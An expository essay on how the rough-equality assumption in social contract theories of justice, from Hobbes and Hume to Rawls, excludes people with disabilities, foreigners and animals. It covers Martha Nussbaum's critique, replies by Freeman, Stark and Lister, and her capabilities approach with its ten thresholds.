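# Disability, nationality and species: whom theories of justice among rough equals leave out

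## Rough equality as a condition of justice in Hobbes, Hume and Rawls

A theory of justice is an account of what people can claim from one another as a right, not merely as a kindness. Many of the best-known theories belong to the social contract tradition, in which the just rules are those that people would agree to live under. Philosophers in this tradition have usually imagined the parties to this agreement as roughly equal in power, meaning that no party is so much stronger than the others, in body or mind, that it can safely dominate them. Parties who are roughly equal in this sense can still differ greatly in wealth and talent. Rough equality is also distinct from equal moral worth.

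The assumption of rough equality gives each party a reason to come to terms with the rest. It also affects who counts as a party, and the American philosopher Martha Nussbaum argues that it leaves out people with severe disabilities, foreigners and animals. She made this case in lectures, in *Beyond the Social Contract* (2004), before expanding it into her book *Frontiers of Justice* (2006). The idea she criticizes runs from Thomas Hobbes through David Hume to John Rawls, though the three use it quite differently.

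### Hobbes: why equals make peace

In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes admits that some people are stronger or quicker than others, but argues that the difference matters little because the weakest person can still kill the strongest, either by a secret plot or by joining with others who face the same danger. He also argues that people are roughly equal in mental ability. Prudence comes from experience, which everyone gains equally in equal time, and he takes the fact that nearly everyone is content with their own share of wisdom as the best sign that it is equally distributed.

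Equality of this kind makes people dangerous to one another. People of similar ability have similar hopes of getting what they want, so when two people want something only one can have, they become enemies. Each has reason to strike first, since waiting gives the other an advantage. Some also fight for reputation. Hobbes concludes that where no common power keeps order, there is a war of every man against every man, by which he means a constant readiness to fight rather than continuous battle. Nobody farms or builds, because nobody can count on keeping what they produce.

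The way out of this war depends on the same fact about killing. A person who could win the war outright would not need to agree to terms, but nobody can, and everybody fears death and wants a comfortable life. So each does better to give up the right to do whatever he likes, provided that others do the same, and to keep only as much liberty against them as he would allow them against himself. Hobbes calls this mutual transfer of rights a contract. For him, justice means keeping such agreements, and it begins only once a government can punish those who break them.

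Hobbes does not rely only on the factual claim that people are roughly equal. In *Of Other Lawes of Nature*, the fifteenth chapter of *Leviathan*, he writes that even if nature has made people unequal, they must still acknowledge one another as equals, because people who think themselves equal will make peace only on equal terms. The argument now requires only that the weaker party believe itself equal and be able to cause trouble by refusing unequal terms. It still does not protect someone whose refusal the others could ignore without loss.

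In the thirty-first chapter, *Of the Kingdome of God by Nature*, Hobbes accepts that if equality had failed altogether and one man had irresistible power, there would have been no reason for him not to rule everyone at his own discretion. He derives God's right to rule from the same kind of power, and explicitly not from the creation of mankind. His answer to the "Foole", an imagined sceptic who asks why people should keep a promise when breaking it would benefit them, is a decent one only for those who need confederates. Hobbes replies that no one can survive by his own strength without confederates, and that confederates will not knowingly keep a cheat among them.

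### Hume: when justice has no use

Hume reached a similar limit by asking what use the rules of justice have for society, rather than what a frightened individual would agree to, as Hobbes had. By justice he meant chiefly the rules of property and promising. In *Of Justice*, the third section of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he imagined changing the human situation one feature at a time until those rules no longer served a purpose.

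Hume argues that the obligation of justice lapses when justice becomes useless, and he gives several examples. If nature supplied everything anyone could want, nobody would divide goods into mine and yours, just as nobody divides up the air. If goods were scarce but everyone cared for others as much as for himself, people would share without needing rights, as families partly do already. In a shipwreck or a famine in a besieged city, scarcity is so severe that survivors may seize whatever keeps them alive. A decent man who falls among ruffians, beyond the reach of law, must arm himself with any sword he can find, whoever owns it. The circumstances of justice are those of ordinary life, which lies between these extremes. Goods are limited but labour can increase them, and people favour themselves and their friends but can learn the advantages of fair dealing.

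Hume then adds a further condition, rough equality. He imagines a species of creatures living among human beings, rational but so much weaker than us in body and mind that they could never resist, or make us feel their resentment however badly we provoked them. He says the laws of humanity would oblige us to give them "gentle usage", but we would not, properly speaking, be under any restraint of justice towards them. They could hold no property or right against us, and would keep their possessions only by our permission. We would command and they would obey, and Hume will not call this society, which "supposes a degree of equality".

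Hume's creatures are rational, have needs, and own things we covet. He excludes them from justice only because they lack the means to make their ill-treatment inconvenient for us. Justice would still be useful to them. Hume can call it useless only because he considers the convenience of a society from which he has already excluded them for being weak. In *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, Zagorac (2015) says that justice operates among those who are vulnerable to each other, while humanity governs conduct towards those to whom we are not vulnerable. This division leaves open whether humanity is a strong enough motive to protect the weak.

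Hume then turns to real cases. He says that animals are plainly in the situation of the powerless creatures. He writes that the great superiority of "civilized Europeans" over Indians, whom he calls barbarous, tempted the Europeans to imagine that they stood in the same position towards the Indians, and so to throw off all restraints of justice "and even of humanity". The words "tempted" and "imagine" suggest that he thought the Europeans were wrong. He says that many nations reduce women to something like slavery and deny them all property. In his view, men have enough bodily force when united to keep up this tyranny, but women can commonly use their tact and charm to break the men's alliance and share in the rights of society.

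These remarks are less reassuring than they first seem. Hume condemns the cruelty to the Indians as a failure of humanity, but he attributes women's share in rights to their ability to divide the men who would rule them, and he mentions no claim they would have had without that ability. On this theory, any mistake the Europeans made about justice in America was a mistake about how their power compared with the Indians'.

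Scholars disagree about who Hume's creatures are meant to be. Zagorac reports that Nussbaum takes Hume's criteria to exclude women and people with physical and mental disabilities as well as animals. Simon Hope answers that Hume wrote of a separate *species*, and that rough equality of power shows how much human agents depend on one another, so no such inequality could arise between human beings. Jacqueline Taylor holds that human beings can make their resentment felt "except in extreme cases". Hope's reading fits Hume's wording, but it does not help much with the extreme cases that matter here, because a person with a profound intellectual disability may be just as unable to resist as the creatures Hume imagined. Brian Barry, a British political philosopher, imagined the human race in the creatures' position, facing a species with far more advanced technology.

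Hume also writes that as separate societies begin to deal with one another for mutual convenience, the boundaries of justice grow in proportion to the strength of their connections. Foreigners can therefore come within justice, but only as trade and contact make rules between the societies useful.

### Rawls: equals behind a veil

John Rawls, who revived social contract theory in the twentieth century, adopted Hume's list and claimed to add nothing essential to it. In section 22 of *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, Rawls (1999) defines the circumstances of justice as the normal conditions that make human cooperation both possible and necessary. The objective circumstances are that many people live in the same territory at the same time, under moderate scarcity, with roughly similar physical and mental powers, or at least powers such that no one can dominate the rest. All are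 vulnerable to attack, and the united force of others can block anyone's plans. The subjective circumstances are that people have their own plans of life, make conflicting claims on what they jointly produce, and judge imperfectly.

Rawls's phrase about domination is looser than Hobbes's claim, because it rules out a single master but does not strictly guarantee that every member could resist. When Rawls shortens the list "for simplicity", he stresses moderate scarcity and conflict of interests and omits the similarity of powers. A defender could conclude that rough equality was never essential to him. Nussbaum replies that Rawls never gives up the condition, and that it determines who is present when the parties begin to choose principles of justice.

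The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains that Rawls asks us to imagine free and equal persons who must agree on principles for their society. In this "original position", they are behind a "veil of ignorance" that deprives them of all knowledge of their personal characteristics and their social and historical circumstances. Someone who does not know whether he is rich or poor cannot tailor the rules to suit the rich. Rawls also makes the parties mutually disinterested, meaning that they take no interest in one another's interests. He does not think real people are like this, but he wants principles that do not presuppose extensive ties of natural affection.

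Rawls's parties do not know their own aims, so he has them choose on the basis of primary goods: rights, liberties, opportunities, income, wealth and the social bases of self-respect. A person can be presumed to want these whatever else he wants, and Rawls also uses them to measure who is better or worse off. He argues that the parties would choose equal basic liberties for all and fair equality of opportunity, and would allow economic inequalities only where these benefit the worst-off.

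The device is based on a picture of the citizen as someone with two moral powers. One is a capacity for a sense of justice, which is the ability to propose fair terms and keep to them. The other is a capacity for a conception of the good, which is the ability to form and pursue a view of what makes life worth living. The primary goods are what people with these two powers need.

Rawls rejects the idea that the strong may take what they can. Rights secured by justice, he writes in the book's opening pages, reprinted in *A Theory of Justice Excerpts* (2015), "are not subject to political bargaining". In section 23 he denies that "to each according to his threat advantage" is a conception of justice. He illustrates this with a 1955 lecture in which the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite used game theory to divide playing time between two musicians. Matthew, a trumpeter, would rather they both played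 at once than neither played, while Luke, a pianist, would prefer silence. Matthew can therefore threaten to play regardless, so Braithwaite gives him 26 evenings to Luke's 17. Rawls remarks that something has clearly gone wrong. Bargaining theory accepts whatever starting point the parties happen to have, and the veil of ignorance is meant to provide a fair one.

In Rawls's theory, power does not determine anyone's share, but he still describes questions of justice as arising among people of similar power.

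### Mutual advantage and impartiality

Barry thought that theories of this sort conflate two ideas. According to the University of California Press's summary, his *Theories of Justice* (1989) separates two accounts of what justice is. One is that justice arises because everyone benefits from limits on the pursuit of self-interest, and the other connects justice with impartiality. Hobbes holds the first view, as does David Gauthier, its leading modern defender. Theorists who derive justice from self-interested bargaining are called contractarians, and those who derive it from agreement under fair or moral constraints, such as Rawls and T. M. Scanlon, are called contractualists.

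An invented example shows how the first idea works. A and B can each make 10 units of goods alone, or 30 together. C would add 2 to the joint product but needs 8 to live. Including C would raise the total to 32 but leave only 24 for A and B after C receives 8, so they leave C out and keep 30.

The result changes if C can destroy 8 units of what A and B produce, and will do so if excluded. Excluding C then yields 22 units (30 minus 8), while including C still yields 24, so A and B include C. C's needs and contribution are the same as before, so C's standing has changed only because of C's power to harm. With these numbers, A and B do better by including C once C can destroy more than 6 units, which is the net loss from including C.

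A pact with C would leave all three better off than no agreement. A and B would split 24 evenly and get 12 each, more than the 10 each makes alone, and C would get 8 instead of nothing. But A and B could get 15 each by agreeing without C, and C, being harmless, has no way to dissuade them. C's inclusion is therefore compatible with mutual advantage, but whether it happens depends on bargaining power.

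Under impartiality, the same figures lead to a different result. If the parties did not know which of the three they would turn out to be, they would compare 15, 15 and 0 with 12, 12 and 8, and anyone worried about ending up in the worst place would include C. This reasoning works only if a party might turn out to be C. Nussbaum points out that Rawls lets his parties know that their strength and intelligence fall within the normal range.

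Barry replaced the veil of ignorance with a test from Scanlon, as Cross (2001) explains in *A Theory of Impartial Justice*, a review of essays on Barry's work. In this test, people who know exactly who they are look for rules that no one could reasonably reject, and each wants rules that others with the same motive could also accept. Barry also required that inequalities be justifiable to those who get least, and held that how well others are doing is no justification to them. By that standard C can reject exclusion, whether or not C can destroy anything, because exclusion leaves C 8 worse off and A and B each only 3 better off.

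Barry's main complaint against mutual advantage concerned motive. He argued that a theory of justice must name a criterion for just rules and a motive for obeying them, and that the two must fit together. Self-interest leads people to agree to rules, but then tempts them to cheat whenever they can do so unseen. Gauthier answered that people do best over a lifetime if others trust them, and that the surest way to seem trustworthy is to be trustworthy. Jonathan Wolff, another contributor to the volume, thought the outcome depended on how much cheating actually went on, and saw no reason why a theory of justice should have to address motive. Cross considers the dispute irrelevant because he thinks the purpose of justice is to overcome self-interest, however well organised that self-interest might be. Even if Gauthier is right, his answer covers only people whose trust is worth having, since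 A and B lose nothing when the harmless C distrusts them.

Wolff (1996) notes that Barry later added a third model, justice as reciprocity. In Cross's account, this model keeps mutual advantage as the criterion of justice but makes fairness the motive. Barry rejected the combination because people moved by fairness have no reason to uphold terms that are mutually advantageous but plainly unfair.

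Richard Arneson objected that the test of reasonable rejection in Barry's own theory requires only that people follow the rules that moral reasons best support, which leaves open what those rules are. Matt Matravers argued that impartiality can be defended against mutual advantage only by assuming a substantial prior commitment to human equality. Barry conceded this. He was working out what follows for people who already accept that commitment. If A and B do not accept it, his theory still implies that they are treating C unjustly, but it cannot show them that they would gain by stopping.

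## Nussbaum's argument that contract theories leave people and animals out

Nussbaum directs most of her criticism at Rawls because she thinks his theory of justice is the strongest we have. Rawls builds fairness into the situation in which his parties choose, so she considers him better placed to help people with disabilities than a theorist who starts from self-interest alone. She asks philosophers to keep working on alternatives with disabled people, foreigners and animals in mind, though she does not ask them to reject Rawls.

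Her general argument runs as follows:

1. The parties who choose principles of justice are roughly equal in power and ability.
2. They cooperate because each expects to gain from it.
3. They choose principles for themselves, so the people who choose are also the people whom the principles cover.
4. Some human beings, and all other animals, lack the power, the productivity or the reasoning that a party needs.
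5. A contract theory therefore considers them late, or not at all.

In her *Review of Frontiers of Justice*, the philosopher Margaret Urban Walker (2008) divides the starting assumptions a little differently. She lists the circumstances of justice; the assumption that the parties are free, equal and independent; the aim of mutual benefit; and the assumption that each party cares only about its own prospects. Independence is worth listing on its own because nobody is independent for a whole life. Everyone begins as a baby, and many people need care again when they are ill or old.

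Rough equality and mutual advantage support each other in this argument. As the example of A, B and C showed, people who cooperate for gain have no reason to include someone who takes more than she contributes and cannot harm them. So the parties are rough equals because they make the agreement for mutual advantage.

### Framers and beneficiaries

Under the third premise, those who cannot help choose the principles are also left without their protection. Nussbaum argues that contract theories conflate two questions, "Who frames the principles?" and "For whom are the principles framed?" In ordinary lawmaking, the answers often differ. An infant cannot help write a law against child neglect, but legislators can write it for her sake. In a contract theory the answers are the same, because people are imagined choosing terms for their own life together. Choosing terms requires reasoning, so the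 principles are framed only for those who can reason.

Nussbaum uses utilitarianism, which judges actions by their effect on total well-being, as an example of a theory that separates the question of who frames principles from the question of whom they benefit. Utilitarians count the suffering of every sentient creature, including many that could never discuss a principle. She still rejects utilitarianism, chiefly because it allows great benefits to some to outweigh terrible treatment of others.

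The distinction does not settle who the beneficiaries should be. Nussbaum still needs a positive reason to include someone, and she finds it in the dignity of living creatures with needs and abilities of their own. The distinction also leaves a practical difficulty, which she acknowledges in the case of animals. They cannot revise principles that turn out badly for them, so they depend on the framers to notice.

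Rawls postpones considering people who fall short of his description of a citizen until the legislative stage, when lawmakers apply principles that the parties have already chosen. By then, he says, lawmakers will know how common various disabilities are and can balance the cost of treating them against other government spending. Nussbaum objects that if the basic principles do not cover people with severe disabilities, lawmakers who help them do so in effect out of charity. She also objects to the principles themselves, because the parties draw up the list of primary goods as if nobody ever needed extensive care. The list therefore omits care, although nearly everyone needs it at some time. Rawls also makes the parties' agreement final, with "no second chance", so the people he considers later cannot reopen it.

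### Three features of Rawls's theory

Nussbaum criticizes three partly independent features of Rawls's theory. A defender of the contract could give up some of them more easily than others.

Nussbaum first objects to Rawls's use of primary goods, particularly his ranking of social positions by income and wealth. Two people with the same income can be able to do very different things if one of them uses a wheelchair, a point she takes from the economist Amartya Sen. She adds that Rawls complicates his own ranking by calling the social bases of self-respect the most important primary good. A group can have adequate incomes while the rest of society treats its members with contempt, and she suggests that gay people in the United States have been in this position. But a contract theory could do without the ranking. Rawls needs it for his difference principle, the rule that economic inequalities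 must benefit the worst-off. If the parties chose a generous social minimum instead, they would not have to rank everyone by income.

Her second target is the Kantian conception of the person, from which Rawls derives the two moral powers. Immanuel Kant located human dignity in the capacity for moral reasoning and thought that everything merely natural, including our own animal side, has only relative worth. Rawls drops Kant's metaphysics, but in Nussbaum's view he keeps the split between our reason and the rest of us. She replies that human dignity is the dignity of a certain kind of animal, which is born helpless and can lose its reasoning through illness or age. The Kantian conception matters a great deal to Rawls's theory, though not to every contract theory. A contract theory must explain how the parties reason, but it could treat their reasoning as bound up with bodily need. Nussbaum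 expects that this would still leave difficulties, though perhaps smaller ones.

She considers only the remaining feature, rough equality combined with mutual advantage, to lie at the heart of the whole social contract tradition.

*Disability and the Social Contract* (Silvers and Stein 2008) presents Nussbaum as making a single claim, that traditional contract theory excludes disabled people, poor nations and animals. The causes of exclusion differ, however. A person who uses a wheelchair has both moral powers, so the Kantian conception cannot explain why Rawls sets severe physical disability aside. Nussbaum's explanation is that redesigning buildings and workplaces for a small number of people usually costs more than they will then produce. Citizens of a very poor country also have both moral powers, but richer countries may gain little by treating that country as an equal. Animals and some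 people with profound intellectual disabilities are excluded both by the Kantian conception and by the requirement of mutual advantage. A theorist who replaced the Kantian conception but kept rough equality and mutual advantage would therefore still have trouble with all three groups.

### The problems that Rawls listed himself

Rawls acknowledged these difficulties in his later book *Political Liberalism*, where he names four hard problems for his theory: what we owe to people with disabilities, whether temporary or permanent; justice between countries; what we owe to "animals and the rest of nature"; and how much each generation should save for those that follow. He thinks he can extend his theory to future generations and international justice, but says it "may fail" on disability and animals.

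Rawls allows for two explanations of such a failure. Political justice may not cover everything, in which case we would need another part of morality to work out how to treat animals. Or the problem may be one of justice and his theory may be wrong about it, and he says we cannot know how serious this fault is until someone examines the case. Nussbaum takes up the second possibility and offers her work as part of that examination. She also disputes his optimism about international justice, so she includes foreigners on her list although Rawls did not expect his theory to fail them.

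Nussbaum sets future generations aside because she agrees with Rawls that his theory can deal with them. This concession is awkward for her because it means that a contract theory can evidently frame principles for people with no bargaining power. People born two hundred years from now cannot bargain with us, repay us or harm us, so they have less power over us than almost any living person. Yet Rawls's parties act as their trustees, as Nussbaum notes.

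Nussbaum could answer that future people are a special case. Rawls assumes that they will be ordinary cooperating citizens, so they differ from the parties only in when they live. That seems right, but if it is, people have a place in Rawls's theory because they can cooperate with somebody, not because they can force the present parties to reach an agreement with them.

### Whether Rawls relies on mutual advantage

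Samuel Freeman, who edited Rawls's *Collected Papers*, answered Nussbaum in the *Texas Law Review* in 2006. He argued that Rawls bases cooperation on reciprocity between people who respect one another, not on a bargain for gain. As Lister explains in *Justice and Reciprocity* (2010), Freeman thinks critics confuse the parties in the original position with the citizens who use it to think about justice. The parties pursue their own interests, but the citizens accept the veil of ignorance because they already want fair terms.

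Nussbaum had granted most of this in her lectures, where she writes that the parties represent only one part of a person and that the veil supplies the moral part. She objects that the veil explains why the parties must respect everyone the theory includes, but not why the theory would include people whose needs exceed anything they can produce. Citizens who value justice for its own sake could see good reasons to include these people, but Rawls does not let the parties act on those reasons.

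Freeman's other point is that Rawls always meant mutual benefit relative to a fair baseline, not relative to what people could get without an agreement. Stark (2009), in *Contractarianism and cooperation*, identifies that baseline as an equal division. In the earlier example, A and B can make 30 units together, while C would add 2 and needs 8. Including C leaves A and B with less than they would have without C. But equal shares for all three would be about 10.7 units each, and relative to that baseline, giving A and B 15 each and C nothing does not benefit everyone. On Freeman's reading, excluding C therefore fails the test of mutual benefit, provided that C is one of the people entitled to an equal share. If only A and B are entitled to one, the baseline is 15 each and C's share is not considered.

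Barry made a related objection to Allan Gibbard, who placed Rawls between self-interest and complete impartiality. On Gibbard's reading, Rawls's citizens act on a principle of treating well those who treat them well. Barry replied that returning good for good, even from a fair baseline, still lets them leave out anyone who has no benefit to return. A Polish article, *Korzyść czy wzajemność?* ("Benefit or reciprocity?"), sides with Freeman and describes Rawls's contract as a tool to protect the weak from exploitation. That is a fair description in the case of a poor labourer, who is a party to the contract, but Nussbaum is asking about people who are not parties to it.

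Some of Nussbaum's evidence from Rawls's text is thin, though. Rawls writes that behind the veil the parties have no basis for bargaining "in the usual sense", and she infers that they must be bargaining in an unusual one. But people who know nothing that distinguishes them from each other have nothing to trade, and any one of them could work out the result alone. Nussbaum also says that Rawls treats Hume's rough equality as his theory's counterpart to the state of nature, the lawless condition from which earlier contract theorists began. In her third lecture she cites the same page of Rawls to say instead that the counterpart is the equality of the parties in the original position. The veil produces that equality, regardless of how strong anyone is.

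Stark goes further and argues that Rawls's theory does not need rough equality. In a bargaining theory, very talented people refuse to agree to rules because they can see they would do better by dominating or ignoring everyone else. Rawls's parties do not know how talented they are, so if it is rational for them to agree, this cannot depend on their having similar talents. Stark also observes that Rawls no longer mentions equality of ability when he describes the circumstances of justice again in *Political Liberalism*.

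Rawls does make an assumption that has much the same effect, which Stark calls the "fully cooperating assumption": every citizen can take a full part in social cooperation over a complete life. To show what it changes, she distinguishes a strict from a relaxed idea of mutual advantage. On the strict idea, the principles benefit all contributors and nobody else, while on the relaxed idea they may also benefit other people. She argues that the original position by itself leads only to the relaxed idea, since parties who do not know their abilities do not know whether they can contribute. Rawls reaches the strict idea by stipulating that all citizens can cooperate fully.

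Nussbaum holds that the fiction of the fully cooperating citizen is "woven deeply into the very idea of a contract for mutual advantage". If Stark is right, this is too strong, because Rawls could remove the stipulation that citizens cooperate fully and his parties would still have a rational choice to make. Stark thinks he included it because he wanted the difference principle to apply only among people who can both give and receive. Lister points out a practical reason to limit the principle. If it covered differences in natural ability as well as in wealth, a society might have to spend vast sums on ever smaller improvements for its most disabled member. So Nussbaum seems right about whose claims Rawls postponed, but wrong that the contract forced him to postpone them.

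Stark denies that the postponement demotes anyone. In her interpretation, being a person is enough to have a claim to justice, and the difference principle merely leaves open how large a share people who cannot contribute should have. A different principle could determine that share, and she thinks separate treatment might suit the particular moral problems that dependency raises. This defence would be more persuasive if Rawls had supplied the other principle. Without it, people who cannot cooperate have a claim of justice whose content is unknown, and they must wait for lawmakers to weigh it against the rest of the budget.

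### When justice is needed and whom it covers

Much of the disagreement is about how to interpret the circumstances of justice. They might be the conditions under which a society needs rules of justice. In that case, it is enough that most of its members are roughly equal and must share limited goods, and the rules they adopt can cover everybody, including a newborn baby. Or they might be the conditions each individual must meet to be owed justice, including being strong enough. Hume uses rough equality in this second way, since the powerless creatures he imagines live among human beings who already have rules of justice for themselves.

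Rawls's definition of the circumstances of justice concerns the conditions for cooperation, so it fits the view that they determine when justice applies better than the view that they determine whom it covers. His account of natural duties, which people owe one another regardless of any institution or promise, also fits the first view better. As Lister notes, Rawls says that we owe the natural duty of justice to everyone with the two moral powers, whether or not they make a net contribution to what society produces. If that is how Rawls understood the circumstances of justice, Nussbaum is mistaken to think that rough equality by itself excludes a disabled citizen from his theory. Rawls postpones that citizen's claims by assuming that all citizens are fully cooperating.

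Even so, this reading helps only weak individuals who live in a society of rough equals, not a whole population that faces a much stronger one. If one group can dominate all the others, the conditions Rawls lists do not hold, and it is unclear why that group would owe the others justice at all. Nussbaum takes nearly the opposite view. Walker reports her as saying that large differences in power "might make questions of justice more urgent".

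If the circumstances of justice do determine whom justice covers, all of Nussbaum's criticism stands, but Rawls then contradicts himself, because he also holds that the moral powers are enough to give someone a claim to justice. They are not enough if the person must also be roughly equal in power to everyone else.

On people who lack the moral powers, Freeman points out that Rawls called these powers sufficient for a claim to justice but did not call them necessary. Lister finds that Rawls's reasons were pragmatic. Rawls thought that even if the powers were necessary, withholding justice from people who lack them would pose too great a risk to just institutions. This gives officials a good reason not to look for citizens to exclude, but it does not give a person with a profound intellectual disability a claim of her own. Rawls's treatment of animals is also hard to reconcile with Freeman's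 point, since he puts them outside justice because they lack these powers, leaving only duties of compassion and humanity toward them.

Lister tries to improve on these replies by arguing that the point of reciprocity is to create a relationship in which people recognise each other as equals. A person damages that relationship if she could do her part but refuses, whereas someone who is unable to do it shows no disrespect. Reciprocity therefore limits only what we owe to people who are unwilling to contribute, and people with severe physical disabilities have the same claim as other citizens to the benefits of cooperation.

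He accepts, however, that we cannot owe justice to beings wholly incapable of mutual recognition, except perhaps those who once had the capacity or will develop it. He does not regard this as a flaw, because we would still have duties of humanity towards them and he fears that stretching justice to cover everyone would weaken what it demands. As evidence, he notes that Nussbaum is prepared to consider replacing the difference principle with a generous social minimum, which is less egalitarian. His version of Rawls excludes far fewer people than Nussbaum's, but those it excludes are among the least able to protect themselves.

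### Which contract theories the criticism damages most

Nussbaum's argument is strongest against theories in which justice is only the outcome of a bargain. Gauthier accepts all her premises and openly concludes that people who lower the average level of well-being fall outside the moral relationships his theory supports. A contractarian of this kind cannot call that result unjust, because he has no standard of justice apart from the bargain. Hobbes avoids the conclusion only by claiming that human beings are roughly equal. Stark replies that this is plainly false of young children and people with severe impairments, whatever alliances they might join.

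Nussbaum's argument partly succeeds against Rawls. Rawls rejects shares based on bargaining strength, and he need not deny that people who cannot contribute have claims of justice. But he settles the basic principles without including these people, and does not say what their claims are.

Most of the premises do not apply to Scanlon's contractualism. It does not rely on Hume's circumstances of justice or explain the parties' agreement by the advantage they get from it. *From contracts to capabilities and back again* (2008) defends contractualism against Nussbaum and proposes Scanlon's work as a basis for reconciling it with the capabilities approach. Nussbaum sets Scanlon's theory aside, partly because it concerns morality in general and not a society's basic institutions. That reason does not apply to Barry, who built a theory of justice on Scanlon's test of reasonable rejection.

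Both still face Nussbaum's distinction between framers and beneficiaries. A person with a profound intellectual disability cannot reject a rule, reasonably or otherwise, and neither can a pig. Scanlon suggests either that trustees could do so for them or that contractualism covers only one part of morality. Nussbaum prefers the second suggestion as ethics, but she thinks it is inadequate for a theory of basic political institutions because it would leave to another theory so much of what those institutions must arrange, including the care of everyone who is very young, very old or seriously ill.

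## Capability thresholds as entitlements that need no bargaining power

Nussbaum begins her own theory with what a person needs to live decently, rather than with an agreement between people, and derives from those needs what others must provide. She builds it on the capabilities approach, which Sen, an economist, developed to compare how well people's lives are going. A capability, in their sense, is something a person is actually able to do or be, such as reading, staying healthy or taking part in politics.

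### What income fails to measure

Nussbaum uses the wheelchair example against Rawls's ranking by income, and it is Sen's best-known argument for the capabilities approach. Nussbaum (2003), in *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, concludes from it that people need different amounts of resources to reach the same level of ability. Suppose two people each have $30,000 a year, and one spends $6,000 on a wheelchair and taxis. She has $24,000 left for everything else, and may still get around less easily than the other person.

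An extra $6,000 would close the gap in money, but it would not help her board a bus without a ramp or work in an office reached only by stairs. What she can do depends partly on how other people have built the town, which a measure of income misses even when it is corrected for her extra costs. Nussbaum adds that towns already cater to the limits of most people's bodies. They pave roads for people who travel by car and build steps low enough for most people to climb.

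Sen's point also covers differences other than disability. A pregnant woman needs more nutrients than other women. In a country that discourages girls from attending school, teaching a girl to read usually costs more than teaching a boy, so equal spending would leave girls behind boys in reading.

Nussbaum distinguishes internal capabilities, which are the abilities a person has developed, from combined capabilities, which also require circumstances that allow the person to use them. Someone who can argue well about politics but would go to prison for doing so has only the internal capability. For Nussbaum, justice concerns combined capabilities, and it concerns what people could do rather than what they choose to do. In Sen's example, a fasting person and a starving person both go without food, but the fasting person could eat.

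### From dignity to a claim on government

In *Creating Capabilities*, Nussbaum (2011) argues from human dignity to a list of capabilities, then to a threshold for each, and finally to a claim on government to secure those thresholds. She admits that dignity is a vague idea and does not treat it as self-evident. She explains it through related ideas, especially respect and a creature's active striving. She holds that people in degrading conditions still have dignity, but compares it to an unpaid promissory note.

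Aiming at dignity also supports different policies than aiming at satisfaction. Many children with severe cognitive disabilities might be content without schooling, but Nussbaum holds that leaving the mind of a child with Down syndrome undeveloped fails to respect that child's dignity.

She then asks which freedoms are so central that a life without them is not worthy of human dignity. Facts about human nature cannot settle this. People are naturally capable of cruelty, and also of learning to whistle "Yankee Doodle Dandy" while standing on their heads, but no government need support either. Her list has ten entries:

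1. **Life:** living to the end of a life of normal length.
2. **Bodily health:** good health, including reproductive health, with enough food and adequate shelter.
3. **Bodily integrity:** moving about freely, safety from assault, and choice in sex and reproduction.
4. **Senses, imagination and thought:** using one's mind with the help of a decent education and with freedom of expression and religion.
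5. **Emotions:** loving, grieving and feeling justified anger, without fear stunting one's emotional growth.
6. **Practical reason:** forming a view of what is good and planning one's life in the light of it.
7. **Affiliation:** living with other people and caring about them, and having the social bases of self-respect.
8. **Other species:** living with concern for animals, plants and nature.
9. **Play:** laughter and recreation.
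10. **Control over one's environment:** taking an effective part in politics, and holding property and seeking work on equal terms with others.

Nussbaum sets a threshold, which she describes as an ample minimum, for each of ten capabilities. She adds a premise she thinks is widely shared, that government's job is to make people able to live a dignified and minimally flourishing life. It follows that a government owes every citizen at least the threshold level of all ten. Nussbaum (2014) calls the list a blueprint and connects it with her long interest in constitutional law.

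Nussbaum bases a person's claim on the dignity of human need, so it does not depend on what that person can offer or threaten. In the earlier example, C needed 8 units to live but would add only 2 to what A and B could make. If C needs 8 units to reach the thresholds, C has a claim to 8, provided that the 12 units left for each of A and B keep them above the thresholds too. How much of A and B's output C could destroy does not affect this claim.

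Nussbaum's entitlements do not depend on the ability to reason either. She wants people with cognitive disabilities to have the same capabilities as everyone else, even if someone else must exercise some of them on their behalf. For instance, a guardian might vote for a person who cannot choose a candidate. People who need more help to reach a threshold should get it.

Nussbaum keeps a condition for membership, though a much lower one than Rawls's. A person must have human parents and be capable of some active striving, which excludes people in a permanent vegetative state and babies born without most of the brain. She thinks other animals have claims too, based on their own species' form of life.

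A contractarian would reject the premise about the job of government. Nussbaum's argument, like Barry's, gives A and B no selfish reason to include C. She relies instead on people's compassion and love of justice to make them comply.

### Setting the thresholds

Nussbaum leaves the exact level of each threshold to individual nations, which may reasonably choose different levels because their histories differ. Legislators, courts and constitution writers have to avoid setting a threshold so high that no country could reach it, since every policy would then wrong somebody. An easy threshold would also be a mistake, because citizens could reach it and still lack what dignity requires.

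Whether a proposal belongs above or below the threshold depends on how well its supporters can connect it with other entitlements. The number of supporters does not decide this, because people who have grown used to deprivation may not ask for more. For centuries, few people understood that bodily integrity includes a wife's right to refuse sex with her husband. The case for that right depends on showing how it affects women's health and their equality as citizens and workers.

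Local thresholds raise a problem that Nussbaum leaves open. A lower threshold in a poor country seems disrespectful to the people who happened to be born there. A single threshold for all countries would require richer ones to help pay for it, and might deny nations the right to decide for themselves.

*Nussbaum's political liberalism* examines two of Nussbaum's claims about the threshold: that each nation should set its own, and that no nation currently meets it. The claims are compatible only if a nation can set its threshold too low, because otherwise any government could meet its threshold by lowering it. Nussbaum says that nations may differ only "within certain limits", which implies a minimum for every nation's threshold, but she gives no formula for finding that minimum.

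Each threshold is a separate requirement, so a government cannot make up for a shortfall in one capability with a surplus of another, or with money. Suppose the threshold for each of the ten capabilities is 5 on some scale, and a woman scores 10 on nine but 0 on the other because the state forbids her religion. Her average is 9, but she still has a claim against the government. Nussbaum also applies the thresholds to each person separately, so a prosperous family does not satisfy them if one of its daughters goes hungry.

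### When two thresholds conflict

Sometimes people cannot meet two thresholds at once. Nussbaum's example is poor parents in India who keep their children out of school because the family needs the children's wages to survive. She calls such a choice tragic because every option wrongs someone by denying them something that justice requires. She objects that standard cost-benefit analysis treats this wrong as just another large cost, when nobody would have to bear it in a fully just society.

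Sen concludes that we cannot rank the options in tragic cases. Nussbaum replies that one option may be clearly better even though it is wrong. In Aeschylus's *Seven against Thebes*, Eteocles does something horrible when he chooses to kill his brother, but the alternative is the destruction of the whole city.

Nussbaum argues that people should not only choose the lesser wrong but also change the conditions that forced the choice. The Indian state of Kerala did this by introducing flexible school hours and a free midday meal worth more to families than their children's lost wages. She reports that the programme nearly eliminated illiteracy there, and that India's Supreme Court later required all government schools to provide the meal.

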